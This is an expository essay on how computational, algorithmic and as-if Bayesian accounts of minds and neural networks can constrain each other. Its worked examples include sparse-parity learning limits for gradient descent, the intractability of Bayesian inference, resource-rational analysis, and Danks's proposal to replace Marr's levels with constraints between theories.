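*Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) explains how a computational theory of the mind can conflict with an algorithmic one. Suppose the computational theory holds that people compute a function f, and the algorithmic theory holds that they use a shortcut whose answers sometimes differ from f. On any input where the answers differ, an experiment can confirm one theory only by disconfirming the other. The way to resolve the conflict is to revise the computational theory so that it describes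 the function the shortcut computes.

The test applies only if both predictions are about the same thing. Suppose a posterior gives 80% probability to functions that label the smudged 3 an 8, and a circuit analysis shows that one particular network labels it a 3. These findings don't conflict, because the posterior implies that one network in five will label it a 3.

Each account also has to specify in advance which errors would count against it. In *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, Danks (2013) describes a model that predicts people will answer 93 when asked for 76 + 17. If someone answers 83, the model may be wrong, or the person may have had a lapse of attention that the model was never meant to cover.

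Rival models can all fit the same results if they are given enough allowances of this kind. Cooper and Peebles describe an experiment in which people asked about a virtual patient's symptoms, guessed the disease and learned from feedback. A Bayesian model, a model based on learned associations and a model that tested one hypothesis after another all reproduced the main results. But the Bayesian model needed a bias toward confirming evidence, the association model needed noise that favored recent cases, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a fading memory. Differing predictions can distinguish between accounts only if researchers fix such additions before they see the outputs.

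### Four constraints between accounts

Accounts can also rule each other out before anyone compares outputs. Four constraints hold however we assign the accounts to levels:

| Constraint | Form of the inference | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture can express the claimed function | No setting of the weights computes f, so the network does not compute f | A setting that does, or evidence that the network never meets the inputs on which it must fail |
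| Training can reach the function in the steps available | This method cannot find f within this budget, so this run did not produce f | A run that finds f within the budget, or different data, starting weights or precision |
| The network can compute the function with its resources | Computing f takes more steps than the network performs, so the network does not compute f | A faster procedure, or inputs limited to easy cases |
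| The claimed algorithm yields the observed function | The procedure gives a different output on some input, so the network does not follow it | Evidence that another part of the network corrects the output |

The fire alarm with two sensors illustrates the limit on what an architecture can express. No weights make it sound when exactly one sensor reads 1. Sounding for smoke alone requires w₁ + b > 0, and sounding for heat alone requires w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Staying silent when both sensors read 0 requires b ≤ 0, and staying silent when both read 1 requires w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. We can therefore reject the claim that the alarm detects "exactly one" without testing it. But if smoke and heat never occur together in the building, an alarm that sounds for either one gives the right answer on every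 input it receives.

### Ten hidden bits among fifty

"Exactly one of two" is the smallest interesting case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of certain bits are on. In a larger case, each input has 50 random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of a fixed set of 10 of them are on. The learner has to find out which 10.

There are 10,272,278,170 possible sets of 10 bits. A label can provide at most one bit of information, so even an ideal learner needs about 34 labels to single out one set. A Bayesian who gives every set the same prior probability needs only slightly more. Each wrong set predicts the wrong label half the time, so every example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 34 examples, an average of 0.6 wrong sets remain, and after 40, fewer than 0.01.

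The function is also easy to express and compute. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a single unit that adds up the hidden bits and passes the sum through a zigzag function, which is high for odd numbers and low for even ones. Ten ordinary ReLU units can do the same. By contrast, a procedure that adds up the hidden bits and answers "odd" whenever the sum is above five would fail on any input with six hidden bits on. If a network answers such inputs correctly, it isn't following that procedure.

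The difficulty with parity is in training. A guess that includes only some of the ten hidden bits, even nine of them, labels exactly half of all inputs correctly, the same as a guess that includes none. A learner that improves its guess step by step therefore gets no sign that it is close.

Theorists make this precise with statistical queries. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for averages over the data and receives each answer with an error of up to τ. Gradients are averages too, one for each weight at each step. To identify k hidden bits among n, a learner that asks T such questions needs

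T / τ² ≥ a constant × nᵏ,

where the constant may depend on k. The reason is that any one average can differ noticeably from zero for at most 1/τ² of the possible parities, so an answer of zero rules out only those. With τ = 0.01, each answer may rule out only 10,000 of the 10 billion sets, so the learner may need about a million answers. Getting each answer to that accuracy takes an average over about 10,000 examples, so the total work is again about 10 billion, roughly as much as checking every set.

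Gradient methods with noisy or low-precision gradients face the same limit. The number of computing steps they need must grow like 50 to a power proportional to k, whatever the architecture. This is a theorem that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

### How close real training comes to the limit

Barak and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of 2, 3 or 4 hidden bits in inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits. They used 15 network designs, including networks with 10 to 1,000 ReLU units and single zigzag units, and gave them new examples at every step. For every combination of design, batch size and other settings they tried, there was at least one of four step sizes at which SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Transformers, and networks just large enough to express the parity, were less reliable with small batches.

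Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject blind search as the explanation, although the pattern resembles a search that eventually gets lucky. If the search were blind, some runs would succeed almost at once, but none of a million did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights, not on the random batches. During the plateau, the weights also moved gradually away from their starting values in a way they did not when the labels were pure noise.

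The gradient contains a faint signal about which bits are hidden. Suppose two of five bits, written as 1 and −1, are hidden, and a single ReLU unit's weights all start at 1. With a simple loss, the average gradient has size 0.19 for the weight of a hidden bit and 0.06 for the others. Training therefore amplifies the hidden bits long before the network's answers improve.

This signal weakens quickly as the number of hidden bits grows. With 51 bits (the formula needs an odd number) and 10 of them hidden, the two gradients are about 1.3 millionths and 0.3 millionths. Telling them apart by averaging takes roughly a trillion examples. Barak and colleagues proved that a single step can reveal the hidden bits if the batch is large enough, so a claim about what training can reach has to specify batch size as well as the number of steps.

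The main experiments never had more than 27,405 possible sets of hidden bits. Choosing 10 hidden bits from 50 gives about 375,000 times as many. Training time also grew faster than the small cases suggested once inputs became longer. The experiments therefore support the limit but do not show directly what happens with 10 hidden bits.

Findings about what networks learn rule out one account of how they are trained. Under the neural tangent kernel, a network keeps nearly the same features throughout training and changes only how much each contributes to the output. To be able to fit the parity of any four inputs out of 30, such a learner needs either very large weights or about as many features as there are possible sets of four, which is 27,405. A network with 30 inputs and 10 ReLU units has only 321 weights, too few for that many features, yet networks of this size learned the task. They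 must have developed new features during training, which the neural tangent kernel account doesn't allow.

### Two predictions for one training run

No ordinary network has a prior that spreads probability evenly over sets of 10 bits. Barak and colleagues point out that standard starting weights almost never produce a function resembling a parity of a few bits. A fair test of the Bayesian-posterior account therefore has to use the network's own prior, which requires more examples than an even prior would.

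Suppose the network has 50 inputs, 10 ReLU units and 521 weights in total, and computes parity whenever each weight is in the correct tenth of its range. One setting in 10⁵²¹ then works. By the argument given earlier for guess and check, about 12,000 examples are enough to put nearly all of the posterior on networks with error rates below 10%. If SGD trains on the same examples for a million steps and its accuracy stays at 50%, the as-if reading of the posterior is false for this learner, unless a theorist restricts the posterior to the region SGD can reach.

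Such a failure would come from too few training steps, not too little data. Barak and colleagues found that, on smaller tasks, SGD with weight decay could first memorize a limited training set and then learn parity from it. A conflict seen in a shorter run could therefore disappear with longer training.

### When the limit on gradients lapses

The obstacle is specific to the method, because if the labels have no errors, a computer can find the hidden bits by Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving several equations together. Suppose there are three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 010 have the labels odd, odd and even. The last example shows that the middle bit is not hidden, so the other two show that the first and third bits are. With 50 bits, 60 random examples determine the answer at least 99.9% of the time, and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. Elimination needs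 more examples than the ideal Bayesian only because it does not use the fact that exactly 10 bits are hidden.

Errors in the labels spoil this method because they accumulate as it adds equations together. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time, which makes it almost useless. An ideal Bayesian would still need only about twice as many examples as before. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no method can find a few hidden bits from noisy labels much faster than by searching through the sets. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) still relied on a closely related conjecture, in which any number of bits may be hidden, to show that other learning problems are hard. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) seeks stronger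 evidence that this kind of problem is hard by connecting it to problems about error-correcting codes. If someone refuted the conjecture, the limit on statistical queries would still hold.

Gradient descent can escape the limits of statistical-query learning if its arithmetic is precise enough. In a batch of b examples, each example contributes a share of 1/b to the average gradient. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show that if the computer rounds gradients more finely than 1/(8b), the average still contains recoverable information about single examples. They designed networks whose gradients reveal an example bit by bit over many steps, and whose units then carry out any efficient learning procedure, including Gaussian elimination. With coarse rounding and large enough batches, SGD can do no more than a learner limited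 to statistical queries.

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is much finer than 1/800, so the theorem about low precision does not prove that every network trained with small batches fails at ten-bit parity. But the networks that avoid the limit contain a learning program that their designers built in. For a standard network with random starting weights, the evidence for the limit comes from experiments and from the weakness of the gradient signal.

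Changing the inputs can also remove the obstacle. Suppose each bit is on 10% of the time instead of half the time. The label is then "odd" in 57% of the examples where a given hidden bit is on and in 43% of those where it is off. For a bit that is not hidden, the share is 45% whether the bit is on or off. A learner can use this difference to find the hidden bits one at a time from a few thousand examples, even though the function is the same. A claim that training cannot learn a function should therefore specify the inputs.

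### When Bayesian inference itself is too hard

Parity with clean labels is hard for some methods and easy for others, but some Bayesian problems are hard for every method. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, discusses the task of finding the most probable explanation. This means finding which combination of hypotheses being true or false is most probable, given some observations and a model of how things depend on each other. With 50 possible diseases, for example, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about 36 years to check them all.

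The task is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method can solve every case in a realistic time. Many Bayesian modelers reply that the mind only approximates the answer. But finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, is also NP-hard. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that estimating posterior probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general.

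Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the function itself is hard to compute, so a neural network that produced the same outputs by different steps would face the same limit. This is their answer to another common reply, that people only behave as if they did the calculation, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. They also consider whether evolution or learning could have worked out the answers in advance. Training a network does this in effect, but a network cannot store a separate answer for every input. There are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit inputs, and the digit classifier has only 79,510 weights.

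These results rule out claims about all possible inputs but are compatible with many narrower ones. If the hypotheses depend on each other in a simple enough pattern, finding the best explanation is tractable. The spam network is an extreme case, since it assumes that words appear independently and needs only one addition per word. Kwisthout and colleagues suggest that approximate methods often run fast in practice because modelers test them on cases like these. They advise stating which restrictions make a theory's problem tractable, then checking whether the mind's problems satisfy them.

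Limits on computation can also rule out claims about what trained networks compute. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) points out that transformers by default spend a fixed amount of computation on every input, while exact inference becomes intractable when many hypotheses remain plausible. A transformer therefore cannot compute the exact posterior for every prompt if some prompts require more computation than it performs. The small transformers that matched Bayesian predictors on Markov chains are consistent with this limit, because that task requires little more than counting.

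### Making the limits part of the problem

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, accept that ideal inference is often intractable and include the cost of thinking in the problem. Instead of asking for the best answer, they ask which procedure gives the best balance of accuracy and cost:

h* = the h in H that maximizes E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where H is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, u is the value of the result and E is an average over the situations in which the brain uses the procedure. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points. A careful method that is right 99% of the time and costs 30 points is worth 69 overall, while a quick method that is right 90% of the time and costs 5 is worth 85. The quick method is the resource-rational choice.

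A resource-rational analysis begins with a problem at the computational level. The researcher then proposes a set of basic operations and the time and other resources each one uses, derives the best procedure, compares its predictions with experiments, and revises the assumptions where the predictions fail. This extends the idea of an optimal solution from the computational level toward the algorithmic one. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly found the best procedure already, so people don't have to work it out each time they make a decision.

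This reply meets the constraint on resources but changes the claim. On this account, the system computes whatever function the feasible procedure produces instead of the ideal posterior, much as van Rooij and colleagues recommend. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, calls this move a retreat and thinks it is simply mistaken to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality.

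The costs also need independent support. If the careful method in the example cost 10 points instead of 30, it would be worth 89 and become the better choice, so a researcher who sets the costs after seeing which method people use can justify either one. A procedure's complexity is also a cost, but *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) observes that most such models count only the cost of running the procedure.

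Some of these quantities are easier to determine for neural networks, because the architecture fixes the available operations and researchers can count how many the network performs. Ku and colleagues mention research that uses this approach to decide how many extra tokens a language model should generate before it answers.

But training may be unable to find the best procedure a network could carry out. With 10 ReLU units, the best weights for the 50-bit task compute the parity exactly, with very little computation. A resource-rational analysis of the trained network alone would predict perfect accuracy, even if SGD never did better than chance. Lieder and Griffiths allow for this when they say that the processes that adapt the mind are also limited, so people's procedures are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational. We can often measure those limits in a network by training it again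 with more steps.

### Constraints in place of levels

Danks thinks Marr's levels are too crude to describe such relations. In his view, each level combines three commitments that can vary separately: which parts of a theory are supposed to exist in the system, how closely the theory is supposed to fit, and whether the behavior is supposed to be optimal. Suppose two theories of how people learn about causes use the same equations, but one describes what people ought to conclude and the other only what they do conclude. The second theory explains neither why nor how people reach their conclusions, so it fits none of Marr's levels. The same is true of the as-if reading of network training.

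On this view, the claim that a representation exists has testable consequences. If people have a single concept of a dog, their performance at sorting animals into dogs and non-dogs should be related to their performance at inferring what dogs are like. Similarly, if the digit classifier's loop unit really represents upper loops, disabling it should cause errors on 9s as well as 8s.

Danks proposes looking for constraints between theories instead of relations between levels. One theory constrains another with respect to truth if a change in our belief in the first should rationally change our belief in the second, assuming we understand what both imply. This definition covers the usual case, in which a detailed theory supports or undermines a more abstract one, but it also covers theories that are not at higher or lower levels than each other, such as a theory of how people learn about causes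 and a theory of how they form concepts with causal structure. If both theories use the same kind of representation, evidence for one supports the other.

That makes the proposal well suited to neural networks, where a theory of the learner can conflict with a theory of the trained network even though neither describes a lower level of the other. But Danks offers only a sketch, and his definition does not specify which beliefs should change or by how much. The four constraints in the table are more specific. If we know a standard network was trained for only 1,000 steps with small batches and low-precision gradients, we should doubt that it computes the parity of 10 hidden bits among 50. If tests then show that it does, we should doubt what we were told about its training.
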